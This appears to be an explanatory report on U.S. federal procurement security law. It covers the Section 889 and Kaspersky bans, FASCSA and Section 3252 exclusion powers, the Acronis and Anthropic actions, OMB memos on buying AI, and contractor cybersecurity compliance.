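The current definition of critical technology depends on export control lists. In June 2026 the FAR council proposed to replace it with a simpler test of whether the system could operate adequately without the technology. Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026) describes this and several other proposed changes. Equipment would count as "produced" by a listed company if that company designed it or licensed the intellectual property, so a device could be covered even if another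 company assembled it. But a company would not be using covered equipment merely because it sold, maintained or tested that equipment commercially.

There are two exceptions. The first lets a contractor provide or use a service that connects to another company's facilities, such as backhaul (the links between a central network and local ones), roaming or interconnection. Without it, an employee who made a phone call in a country with Huawei cell towers could put the contractor in breach. The second covers equipment that cannot route user data or allow anyone to see it. Many simple devices qualify, but a contractor may need a technician to confirm this.

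Companies are likely to over-comply where the wording is unclear. For example, the ban covers a Hikvision camera only if it is used for public safety, national security or another listed purpose, and deterring theft from a warehouse may not count as one. Replacing the camera costs a few hundred dollars, so most companies with federal contracts would do that rather than defend a doubtful certification.

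Before certifying that it complies, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry". The interim provision defines this as a review of any information in the company's possession, without an internal or third-party audit, so a company with good equipment records has more to examine than one with poor records. The codified provision requires the inquiry only for the statement about use, but the interim one also requires it for the statement about supply. A separate paragraph in the interim contract clause requires contractors to make the inquiry as well.

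A company that cannot certify must disclose the product, its maker, its function and any available alternatives. The contracting officer then decides whether to seek a waiver, and the interim text in *FAR Overhaul* lets the officer award the contract to a competitor that does not need one. The statute let agency heads grant only temporary waivers of Part B, which had to end by August 2022. The Director of National Intelligence can grant waivers with no fixed end date if they serve national security. In 2020 the Director gave the Pentagon a temporary waiver to keep buying low-risk goods, such as food and clothing, from companies that had not yet replaced their equipment.

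The reporting deadline during a contract has become slightly longer. The original clause, 52.204-25, gave contractors one business day to report covered equipment and 10 more to describe their response, as the Kaspersky clause did. The interim clause sets a 72-hour deadline for all the bans it contains and gives contractors another 72 hours to report any missing details they later discover.

### Which ban flows down

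Only the supply ban flows down to subcontractors. Paragraph (j) of the interim clause requires the contractor to insert the clause in all subcontracts, including those for commercial products, but excludes subparagraph (d)(1), which is Part B. The codified clause has the same exclusion.

The council based this split on the words of the statute. Part B bars agencies from contracting with an "entity" that uses covered equipment, and agencies contract only with prime contractors. Covington's *U.S. Government Releases Awaited* (2020) explains that many in industry had been unsure whether "entity" would include a contractor's parent company, affiliates and suppliers. The interim rule limited the term, for the time being, to the contracting party. A Huawei router in a subsidiary's office therefore does not disqualify the parent unless the parent uses the subsidiary's network.

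The FAR overhaul moved these rules into new clauses, so three sets of numbers are now in circulation.

| Ban | Codified clause | Interim clause, in use since 2025 | Clause proposed in June 2026 | Flows down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky (Section 1634) | 52.204-23 | 52.240-91(b)(2) | 52.240-3 | Yes, to all subcontracts |
| Section 889, Part A (supply) | 52.204-25 | 52.240-91(b)(3) | 52.240-3(b)(3) | Yes, to all subcontracts |
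| Section 889, Part B (own use) | 52.204-25 | 52.240-91(d)(1) | 52.240-3(d)(1) | No |

Bidders' certifications have also moved, from 52.204-24 and 52.204-26 to the interim provision 52.240-90 and the proposed 52.240-2. The old numbers will remain relevant for years because a clause in an existing contract generally stays in force until the parties modify the contract, as Wiley notes in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. Defense contractors also have their own rules, in a separate section of the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) that implements Part A together with an earlier defense ban on Chinese telecom equipment.

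The rewrite also seems to have widened the supply ban. The codified clause bars a contractor from providing covered equipment to the government, while the interim clause also bars it from using the equipment to perform the contract. The interim wording flows down, so a subcontractor may keep a Huawei router in an office that does only private work but may not use it for the government job. The Kaspersky ban also widened, from software used to develop deliverables to software used in any part of performing the contract.

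### Cost and compliance

The government estimated in the analysis accompanying the July 2020 interim rule that Part B would cost contractors more than $11 billion in the first year and more than $2 billion in each later year. Contractors also had little time to prepare, since the council published the rule on July 14 and Part B took effect on August 13. A second interim rule two weeks later (Federal Register, 2020) reduced the paperwork by letting a company that uses no covered equipment say so once a year in the government's contractor database, rather than in every offer.

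A much smaller official figure covers only paperwork. The Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026) gives the FAR council's June 2026 estimate for all the security rules in the rewritten Part 40, including those on Section 889, other exclusion orders and the handling of sensitive government information. The council estimated that 19,894 companies would spend 213,987 hours a year on disclosures, reports and similar paperwork, or just under 11 hours each. Even at $100 an hour, this would come to about $21 million a year. The estimate leaves out the search for banned equipment and the cost of replacing it, which account for most of the expense.

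Public evidence on compliance is thin. In December 2021, TechCrunch and IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, reported that several federal agencies had bought Hikvision and Lorex equipment after Part A took effect. Dahua owned Lorex at the time, so the ban covered Lorex products even though they did not have Dahua's name on them.

The best official evidence is a July 2023 report by the General Services Administration's inspector general on the agency's main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, where sellers had listed prohibited telecom items. The inspector general found that the agency relied too much on contractors' own certifications and on an automated search for banned products, lacked an adequate way to identify products from subsidiaries and affiliates, and had not acted firmly enough against repeat violators. This part of Section 889 should be the easiest to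 enforce, since the agency can check its own catalog.

Part B is harder to enforce because agencies do not routinely inspect the company offices where the evidence is. Enforcement depends largely on companies' own disclosures and on the risk that a whistleblower will bring a False Claims Act case. The cost estimates suggest that contractors took the rule seriously, but nobody has published a reliable measure of how much covered equipment they removed.

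Neither ban has much effect on buyers outside the federal contracting system. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2022 that, between 2015 and 2021, nearly 1,700 state and local governments bought equipment or services of the kinds Section 889 covers. Most of these purchases were probably legal. Section 889 also bars the use of federal grants and loans to buy the equipment, but a city that spends its own money can still buy it from Hikvision.

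### Huawei v. United States

Huawei sued in March 2019 in the federal court for eastern Texas, where its American subsidiary has its headquarters. It argued that Section 889 was a bill of attainder, that it denied the company due process, and that Congress had taken over the executive branch's and the courts' job of judging an individual company.

Huawei had a stronger case than Kaspersky in one respect, because Part B gives private companies a reason to stop buying from Huawei for their own purposes. Section 1634 affects only what the government uses and what contractors supply to it. The D.C. Circuit had emphasized that Kaspersky's other customers were unaffected, but Part B affects any Huawei customer that wants federal contracts.

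In *Huawei Technologies USA v. United States* (2020), Judge Amos Mazzant nevertheless ruled for the government on every claim. He relied heavily on the Kaspersky decision and applied the same three tests. He reasoned that contracting with the federal government is a privilege, not a constitutional right, and that Huawei could still sell to private customers in the United States and to the rest of the world. Companies that preferred Huawei equipment could keep it and give up their federal contracts. He also accepted that Congress was trying to protect federal networks from Chinese interference rather than punish Huawei.

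The decision comes from a single trial judge, so it does not bind other courts. But together with the Kaspersky ruling, it suggests that Congress can name a company and make contractors choose between that company and the government if Congress has a plausible security reason and a record to support it. Both companies were foreign and had a hostile or rival government behind them. An American company could argue that these facts decided both cases, especially if officials had openly said they wanted to punish it. No court has ruled on a statute like this aimed at an American technology company.

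### Checking for a brand and checking for a safety property

A contractor can comply with either law by checking for the named companies. Its purchase records show who made its routers, cameras and antivirus software, and it can ask each supplier whether a banned company made any of its products or their parts. The names can be hard to find, as the licensed Kaspersky engine and the Lorex cameras show. The next ban of this type will be harder to comply with. From December 23, 2027, agencies may not buy electronic products that include certain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). A buyer cannot tell who made every chip in a laptop by looking at it, but someone in the supply chain knows.

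Bans on a particular AI developer, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, work in the same way. A requirement for AI safeguards would be different. If a clause required any model used under a contract to refuse to help build biological weapons, the contractor could not check compliance from its purchase records. Someone would have to test the model, decide how hard to try to get around its refusals, and choose an acceptable failure rate, because a model that refuses a plain request may answer the same request in another form. The result could also change after the test, since the developer of a hosted model can update it at any time, whereas the manufacturer of a Huawei router stays the same.

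The "reasonable inquiry" standard would achieve little for a clause requiring AI safeguards. A contractor that looked only at information in its possession could honestly certify based on the developer's own description of the model. False Claims Act cases would also be harder to win, because a company either had a Huawei router or did not, but lawyers could argue for years about whether a model that failed 2 percent of its tests "refuses" dangerous requests.

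Rule-writers could avoid part of this problem by using a proxy for the safety property. For example, a clause could require that the developer has passed a named test or published a safety report on the model. Contractors could check this almost as easily as a brand, but an unsafe model might still meet the requirement. The affirmative action plans under Johnson's order seem to have had the same weakness by the 2000s, when companies could write the plan without changing whom they employed.

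The government could instead test models itself and publish the results. The drone ban in the Department of Energy text already relies on a central list of prohibited foreign drone makers. A council of federal officials maintains the list, and contractors must search it before they propose or use a drone. A similar list of approved or prohibited AI models would again let contractors comply by checking a name. It would also let whoever kept the list decide which developers could sell to the government, and a developer could lose that market for reasons unrelated to safety.

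## Exclusion orders for supply chain risk, 2010 to 2025

Congress banned Kaspersky and the five Chinese manufacturers by naming them in statutes. It has also given officials standing powers to exclude any supplier they judge to be a security risk. Section 3252, the oldest of these powers, dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) extended the approach to the whole government four months after Section 889.

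Officials can act faster than Congress and can rely on intelligence that legislators could not debate in public. Poor coordination was another reason for the 2018 act. Until then, agencies had dealt with supply chain threats individually or in small groups, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023), an interim rule that put part of FASCSA into contracts.

A standing power to exclude suppliers also lets an official, rather than a legislature, judge a company, and the ban on bills of attainder does not restrain officials. A supplier's protection therefore depends mostly on the conditions in the statute, which vary a good deal.

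### Section 3252

Congress created the power in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011, which it passed in December 2010, and made it permanent in 2018. The current text, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, gives the power to the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

They can use it only for "covered systems", which are national security systems, and for information technology that the Pentagon buys to include in them. National security systems include those for intelligence, cryptology, weapons and the command of forces, and those that hold classified information. Routine payroll and logistics systems generally don't qualify.

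A secretary can exclude a bidder that fails a qualification standard on supply chain risk, or one that gets an unacceptable rating when such risk is an evaluation factor. The secretary can also refuse consent to a subcontract or direct a contractor not to consider a particular source for one. The procurement must already address supply chain risk in its specifications, evaluation factors or a contract clause. If the Army were buying a command network, for example, the secretary could direct the integrator not to buy routers for it from a certain manufacturer. These actions do not cover the integrator's other business with that manufacturer.

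The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR applies the power to contracts through a notice and a clause. The *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022) warns bidders that the government may use the power and may consider secret intelligence about them and their suppliers. The clause requires contractors to "mitigate supply chain risk" in what they supply. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that both apply only to the performance of covered defense contracts, so a contractor may still use a suspect company's products in its commercial work.

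Under Section 3252, a supply chain risk exists if an "adversary" might sabotage a covered system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it, at some stage between its design and its maintenance, in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" it. The definition would cover a manufacturer that hid a remote shutdown switch in a radio for a foreign government, but not one whose radios often broke, because that involves no subversion.

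Section 3252 does not define "adversary". In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that the word means a hostile actor and that Congress had foreign threats in mind. They cite a Senate Armed Services Committee report that presented the power as a response to the "globalization" of the information technology supply chain. They also argue that Congress would not have given American companies fewer protections under Section 3252 than foreign ones receive under FASCSA.

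The committee report is good evidence of what worried Congress in 2010. The argument from procedure is weaker. Congress may have allowed more secrecy because the power covers only the most sensitive systems. The statutory text does not contain the word "foreign", so an American company working for a hostile government could plausibly count as an adversary or an adversary's instrument. No court had interpreted "adversary" before the Pentagon used the power against Anthropic in 2026.

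Before acting, a secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials. He must then find in writing that the supply chain risk makes the action necessary for national security, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The determination may be classified. The statute gives no examples of less intrusive measures, but they presumably include testing a suspect component, isolating it from the rest of a network or buying it from another factory.

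The secretary must also send the relevant committees of Congress a notice that summarizes the risk assessment, lists the less intrusive measures he considered and explains why they were not reasonably available. Congress cannot veto the decision under this section, but the notice gives committee members a record they can question.

The excluded company has no right to notice or to a response. The secretary may also withhold the reasons if he finds that disclosing them would harm national security more than keeping them secret would. The Pentagon then tells the parties only what it must to carry out the action, so a company could lose a subcontract without learning why.

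Court review is also restricted, but only if the secretary has limited disclosure. In that case, "no action undertaken by the agency head under such authority" can be reviewed in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders, or in any federal court. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that "such authority" might mean only the power to withhold information, which would leave the exclusion itself open to challenge. They add that a secretary who has publicly explained an exclusion would struggle to claim that its basis must stay secret, and that courts usually hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly ruled them out.

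### Orders under FASCSA

Congress enacted FASCSA in December 2018 as Title II of the SECURE Technology Act. FASCSA created the Federal Acquisition Security Council. An official from the White House budget office chairs the council, and its other members come from the General Services Administration, the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

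The council investigates suppliers but cannot exclude them. A case can begin with a council member, another government body, or a private person or company whose information the council considers credible. If the council finds a serious enough risk, it recommends that one or more of three officials issue an order. The recommendation must identify the source or product, state the scope of the proposed order, summarize any risk assessment and explain why less intrusive measures would not work.

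The council must send the source a notice with its criteria and, as far as security and law enforcement allow, the information behind the recommendation. The source has 30 days to submit information and arguments against it. Where practicable, the council also describes steps that might lead it to withdraw the recommendation, but it alone makes that decision and no court can review it. The notice stays confidential until an official issues an order, which protects the company from bad publicity if no order follows.

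Three officials can issue exclusion orders, each for a different part of the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security covers civilian agencies, and the Secretary of Defense covers the Pentagon and most national security systems. The Director of National Intelligence covers the intelligence agencies and the systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, a category of classified information about intelligence sources and methods. A government-wide ban therefore needs an order from each of them. When all three issue one, the General Services Administration and the managers of other shared contracts must remove the source or product from those contracts.

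An exclusion order keeps a source or product out of future purchases, while a removal order requires agencies to remove a product from systems they already use. The official must notify Congress of either kind of order and review it at least once a year, and may rescind it.

FASCSA gave the council one year to write interim rules, but the council did not issue them until September 2020. The final rules followed in August 2021. The matching contract clause took effect on December 4, 2023, almost five years after the law was enacted. Congress originally set the act's powers to expire after five years, but extended them before they did.

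### One agency acting alone under Section 4713

Another part of FASCSA, Section 4713, lets an agency head exclude a source from that agency's purchases without a recommendation from the council. It covers the Pentagon and NASA as well as civilian agencies. The agency head can take the same kinds of action as under Section 3252, and can also determine that a source is not "responsible", meaning unfit to receive a contract. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026), reads this as a power to turn away a contractor because it relies on an excluded supplier.

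Section 4713 also covers far more products than Section 3252. Its "covered articles" include telecom equipment, hardware or software that contains any information technology, and "cloud computing services of all types". An AI model running on a developer's servers would be a covered article even if an agency used it only to draft press releases.

In the ordinary procedure, the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend action and find a significant supply chain risk. The agency notifies the source, which has 30 days to respond. The agency head must then consider the response, consult the agency's chief information security officer and determine in writing that the action is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The determination must specify the purchases it covers. Congress then receives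 the recommendation and a summary of the reasons.

An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can delay the notice and make the determination without waiting for a response, and then has 60 days to act on it. Afterward, as soon as practicable, the agency must notify the source, consider its response and change the decision if appropriate. It must inform Congress within seven days of the action. The statute does not define urgency, so an excluded company may have its first chance to respond after its customers have left.

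The rest of the statute limits the power in smaller ways. An agency head can delegate it only to very senior officials and must review every determination each year. Congress also ruled out exclusion "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership", for both Section 4713 actions and council orders. The agency can act only in procurements that already take account of supply chain risk or in a category that the FAR council has added. It might therefore be unable to act under an old contract with no supply chain risk clause.

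### "Any person" and "manipulate"

FASCSA orders and Section 4713 share a definition of supply chain risk that is broader than the one in Section 3252. Under their definition, the danger can come from "any person" who might sabotage a covered article, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function or the information on it.

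Congress replaced "an adversary" with "any person", so an official does not need to show that the person who might act is an enemy. It also used "manipulate" where the older law has "subvert". A vendor that openly changes how its own product works could be manipulating it in the everyday sense, though few people would call that subversion.

The surrounding words support a narrower reading. Courts often interpret a general term at the end of a list by the specific ones before it, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" both imply hostile intent. Endrias and Rozenshtein add that FASCSA's legislative history is about foreign companies such as Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE. The government can reply that Congress had already used "adversary" in Section 3252 but chose a different word for FASCSA.

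Even the broader definition would be a poor basis for requiring AI safeguards. An agency could use it against a model in which an attacker had planted a hidden instruction. But it would be hard to apply to a model that helps users make weapons because its developer never trained it to refuse, since the definition concerns what someone might do to a product, not how safe the product is. Officials who want to require refusals or monitoring would do better to write them into the contract as product requirements.

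### Review in the D.C. Circuit

A source that receives notice of a FASCSA order or a Section 4713 action has 60 days to petition the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. No other court can hear the case except the Supreme Court on further appeal, and the Government Accountability Office cannot consider a bid protest about the action.

The court must set aside an action that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the official's legal authority, contrary to required procedure or without substantial support in the record. These tests resemble those of the Administrative Procedure Act. The government must give the company the unclassified part of the record, but only the judges see the classified part. The company may therefore have to argue against evidence it cannot read, although it is still better off than a company facing undisclosed reasons under Section 3252.

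Only a party that the government has notified can file the petition. A contractor that had built its product around an excluded supplier would probably not qualify unless it also received notice. It could still bring a claim for money under its own contract, because the statute leaves the normal process for contract disputes in place.

### What contractors must do

Clause 52.204-30, published in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), prohibits contractors from providing a product or service banned by an applicable FASCSA order, or using one "as part of the performance of the contract". Unlike Part B of Section 889, the clause does not restrict what contractors use in the rest of their business. The standard text applies the Secretary of Defense's orders to Pentagon contracts and the Secretary of Homeland Security's orders to all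 others. In an alternative version, the contracting officer checks boxes to show which officials' orders apply, and the options include orders from the Director of National Intelligence.

When bidding, a company must search SAM.gov, the government's contractor database, for the phrase "FASCSA order." By submitting an offer, it certifies that it has made a reasonable inquiry and will not provide or use anything that an applicable order prohibits. If it cannot certify this, it must disclose the product and the reason for using it. The agency can then seek a waiver or choose another bidder.

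During the contract, the company must check SAM.gov at least once every three months. If it finds a new order that could affect its supply chain, it must make a reasonable inquiry into whether it provided or used a product the order covers. If it had, it originally had three business days to report the contract, supplier, brand and model, and 10 more to describe its response and how it would prevent a repeat. The interim clause's 72-hour deadline has since replaced these deadlines.

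A new order's prohibition applies to an existing contract only once the government modifies the contract to include the order, but the duty to report applies immediately. A company may therefore have to tell an agency that it uses a product it can still lawfully use. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes such a report as informational but notes that agencies can also terminate contracts, which gives companies a strong reason to stop using the product.

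The removal paragraph applies only to contracts that several agencies share, such as the General Services Administration's catalog contracts. When the contracting officer gives notice, the contractor must promptly remove the excluded source's products from the contract. To require removal under a single-agency contract, the officer has to modify it.

The clause flows down to all subcontracts, including those for commercial products and services, but without the duty to check SAM.gov. A small software supplier three tiers down therefore depends on the companies above it to ask about new orders, although it must make an inquiry and report once it knows of an order that affects it. The FAR Council decided not to exempt commercial or small purchases, reasoning that a risky product is no safer when the public can also buy it or when the purchase is small.

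In the 2023 rule, the council estimated that the clause would cost the public about $105 million a year. No official had issued an order yet, so the council based its assumptions on similar bans. The real cost depends heavily on which suppliers officials exclude. If they ban an obscure product, most companies will pay only to check whether they use it. A ban on a widely used AI model or cloud service could force thousands of companies to rebuild their software.

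### Why a SAM.gov search can miss a Section 4713 action

The clause defines a "FASCSA order" as an order from one of the three officials who act on the council's recommendations. That definition does not cover an agency head's action under Section 4713, and the interim rule behind the clause implemented only the section of the act that created the council. Section 4713 also does not require an agency to publish its determination. A contractor could make every search the clause requires and still not know that the agency had excluded one of its suppliers.

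A contractor would have to learn of the exclusion from the agency, for example when a contracting officer refused consent to a subcontract or directed the contractor to exclude the supplier. Hogan Lovells warns contractors to watch for both kinds of exclusion. The law firm says the FAR Council had a separate proposed rule for Section 4713 in June 2026, more than seven years after Congress created the power. The rule would require bidders to certify that they do not provide or use products subject to an agency-level exclusion, and would add matching duties during the contract.

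When the Pentagon used Section 4713 against Anthropic in March 2026, both Mayer Brown and A&O Shearman told contractors that the exclusion reached them through clause 52.204-30. The clause's own definition does not support this advice. The advice was understandable, since a lawyer risks less by telling a client to report too much than too little. But it made a limited action look like one with duties at every tier, which encouraged over-compliance.

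The four exclusion laws compare as follows.

| | Section 889 | Section 3252 | FASCSA order | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress; the Secretary of Defense can add companies linked to the Chinese government | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | Secretary of Homeland Security, Secretary of Defense or Director of National Intelligence, after a council recommendation | Head of one agency |
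| Target | Telecom and video equipment from five Chinese companies | Any source for national security systems | Any source or covered article | Any source of covered articles for that agency |
| Definition of risk | None; the statute names the companies | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product | Same as for FASCSA orders |
| Reach to subcontractors | Supply ban at every tier; own-use ban on the prime contractor only | Secretary can keep a source out of subcontracts for covered systems | Clause 52.204-30 at every tier | Agency can keep a source out of subcontracts; FAR clause only proposed by June 2026 |
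| Notice to the company | None | None required | Before the order, with 30 days to respond | Before the action, with 30 days to respond; afterward in urgent cases |
| Court review | Ordinary lawsuit, as in Huawei's case | Restricted if the secretary limits disclosure | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

### The order against Acronis

The first publicly known FASCSA order appeared on SAM.gov on September 15, 2025. The Director of National Intelligence issued it against Acronis AG, which Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) describes as a Swiss cybersecurity and data protection company. The order excluded Acronis and its affiliates from all purchases by the intelligence agencies. It also required Acronis products to be removed from those agencies' systems and from all systems that handle sensitive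 compartmented information.

The public learned almost nothing about the reasons for the Acronis order. Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025) reproduces the SAM.gov entry, which attributes the order to information in the notice Acronis had received and refers readers to a page on the intelligence agencies' classified network for more detail. Endrias and Rozenshtein mention reports that Acronis had Russian ties, but the entry does not give those ties as the basis. In Kaspersky's case, by contrast, officials had explained their concerns in open hearings, and the D.C. Circuit had discussed the evidence in a published opinion.

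The entry lists an active date of July 11, two months before it appeared, and an indefinite duration. The reference to a notice suggests that Acronis had a chance to respond before the order, as the law requires. Contractors had no such warning. An engineering firm that used Acronis software to back up its files for an intelligence contract would have had to search its records and report the software within three business days of finding it.

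The order soon affected purchasing outside the intelligence agencies. On September 18, the General Services Administration announced that it had removed Acronis from its online catalog and would modify its catalog contracts to exclude the company's products, according to the law firm Wiley's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* (2025). Civilian agencies of all kinds buy through those contracts, but the Secretary of Homeland Security, who decides on exclusions for civilian agencies, had not issued a public order.

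FASCSA directs the General Services Administration to help with removals when the three officials' orders together amount to a government-wide ban, which had not happened here. Still, Inside Government Contracts found nothing in the rules that explicitly prevents an agency from adopting another official's order, and an agency that runs a catalog has some freedom over what it lists. But the practice weakens the division of authority among the three officials, because one order can act as a nearly government-wide ban. It may also be hard to contest. The act bars separate review of the steps an agency takes to implement an order, so Acronis would probably have had to challenge the original order in the D.C. Circuit.

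Private customers could be affected too. Wiley warned that the Federal Communications Commission might add Acronis to its Covered List of communications equipment and services that the government considers a security threat. The commission had already put Kaspersky on the list. It must draw on findings from a few official sources, including the council and the Director of National Intelligence.

In early March 2026, Endrias and Rozenshtein counted the Acronis order as the only publicly reported use of either FASCSA or Section 3252. There may be earlier exclusions, since a secretary who uses Section 3252 can keep the reasons secret and tell only those who need to know. Endrias and Rozenshtein also found no court decision interpreting either statute and no known case against an American company.

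## AI requirements in federal contracts, 2023 to 2025

The exclusion laws keep suppliers out of government work but set no rules for how the products agencies buy should behave. Joe Biden addressed this for AI in October 2023 by signing Executive Order 14110. Among many other things, the order told the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to bring agencies' AI contracts into line with OMB's rules for using AI. Congress had already asked for this in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, so the requirement remained after the order was revoked. OMB issued three memos on buying AI between September 2024 and December 2025, under two presidents who had different concerns about AI.

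### The Biden memo

OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, gave instructions to agencies. Its requirements applied to a vendor only if an agency wrote them into the vendor's contract.

The strictest terms applied to AI that could affect people's rights or safety. An agency had to be able to test such a system throughout the contract, using its own data, which the vendor should not see. The contract had to describe the vendor's testing and could not stop the agency from disclosing results. Vendors needed, "to the greatest extent practicable", a process for disclosing serious AI incidents within 72 hours, or on a timetable suited to the severity. Each agency decided what counted as serious. OMB's examples included loss of life and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

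A second set of terms covered general-purpose generative AI that an agency bought for wide use, such as a chatbot for all its staff. Vendors had to document their testing before release, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the steps they took to fix problems. OMB encouraged agencies to ask that this cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. Vendors also had to use best practices to prevent harmful output, and agencies had to consider requiring safeguards such as refusing prompts for prohibited content. No later memo came as close to making AI safeguards a condition of sale.

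The memo had large gaps. It did not cover the intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems, or common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. It also left out AI that a contractor chose to use "incidentally" in its work. It directed agencies to adjust their demands depending on whether the vendor had developed the model or only deployed it, but it did not direct them to require vendors to pass the terms down to subcontractors. OMB planned to discuss further rules with the council that manages the FAR, but the FAR still had no AI safety clause at the end of 2025.

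There is almost no experience to show whether the terms worked. Contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI had to comply by December 1, 2024. For everything else, the memo applied to solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, 180 days after its date, and OMB withdrew it 11 days after that.

### What the 2025 memos kept and dropped

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. On April 3, 2025, OMB issued M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. M-25-21 replaced Biden's two risk categories with one, "high-impact" AI. According to the National Law Review, agencies using such systems must, among other things, provide human oversight, offer appeals to people affected by decisions, and stop using systems that fall short of the minimum practices.

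The purchasing memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), kept several provisions of its Biden-era predecessor. Contracts must still let the agency regularly evaluate a system with data the vendor cannot see. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's explicit consent. Terms that require a vendor to correct a system's bad behavior, or to return to an older version when a new one fails, remain optional.

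OMB dropped the requirements for 72-hour incident reports and red-teaming documents, along with the terms on harmful output, and added a policy of buying American AI. Agencies would have learned about dangers to other people through most of the dropped terms, and most of the remaining terms protect agencies as customers.

M-25-22 has the same exclusions and no flow-down requirement. Like the Biden memo, it suggests that agencies consider asking vendors to disclose AI they use in performing a contract, even if the contract isn't for AI.

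### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the large language models that agencies buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

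OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) turned the principles into contract terms for every new purchase of a language model. Agencies must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a developer's summary of training, risks and test results), user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as bias test results or the kinds of output that safety filters block. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

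Like the diversity certification of 2025, the memo directs agencies to label these terms as material to payment. It also lets an agency terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the evidence of compliance comes mainly from the vendor. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to change only where practicable or before extending them.

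Agencies get some safety information as a by-product of the memo, because developers describe their safeguards in system cards and use policies. Agencies must also ask for this information when a model is built into other software. OMB acknowledges that when an agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn or change depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate".

| | M-24-18 (September 2024) | M-25-22 (April 2025) | M-26-04 (December 2025) |
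|---|---|---|---|
| Main demands on vendors | Testing access, red-teaming results, measures against harmful output | Testing access, data protection, easy switching between vendors | Use policy, model or system card, feedback channel |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours where practicable | None | Channel for reporting biased outputs |
| Contractors' incidental AI use | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if administrative |
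| Free open-source models | No general exemption | No general exemption | Exempt, but agencies should check them |
| Flow-down to subcontractors | None | None | None |
| Status | Withdrawn April 2025 | In force | Expires December 2027 unless extended |

### Cybersecurity as a model for spreading a safeguard

The Pentagon has tried for a decade to spread a safeguard through its supply chain. Under its clause on protecting sensitive information, DFARS 252.204-7012, contractors must follow NIST SP 800-171, a government security standard with 110 requirements, such as controlling who can log in. They had until the end of 2017 to meet the standard, and they must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

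The clause goes into all defense contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf items, according to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. A contractor must pass it to any subcontractor whose work involves covered defense information or operationally critical support. If a shipbuilder sends a machine shop a controlled drawing of a valve, for example, it must include the clause in the shop's subcontract. Because the duty depends on the information being shared, the company that sends it knows when the clause applies.

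Until recently the Pentagon mostly took companies' word for their compliance. Since late 2020, contractors have had to post a score that starts at 110 and falls for each requirement they miss, to as low as −203. CyberSheath's *New Study Reveals Only 1% of Defense Contractors Fully Ready* reported in 2025 that 42 percent of the contractors it surveyed had submitted a score. The median score was 60, and 17 percent had negative scores.

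The 2026 edition of the study surveyed 302 contractors and found that the average score had risen from 33 to 51 in a year (MeriTalk, 2026). Of those that had submitted a score, 65 percent were very or extremely confident that it was accurate, down from 89 percent the year before. CyberSheath sells compliance services and benefits from alarming results, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate a rise in the scores.

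In 2021, the Justice Department began a program to bring False Claims Act cases over cybersecurity. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a suit by its former head of cybersecurity compliance. Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses paid $8.4 million in 2025. Georgia Tech paid $875,000 the same year, after the government alleged that it had posted a cybersecurity score of 98 for a fictitious computing environment.

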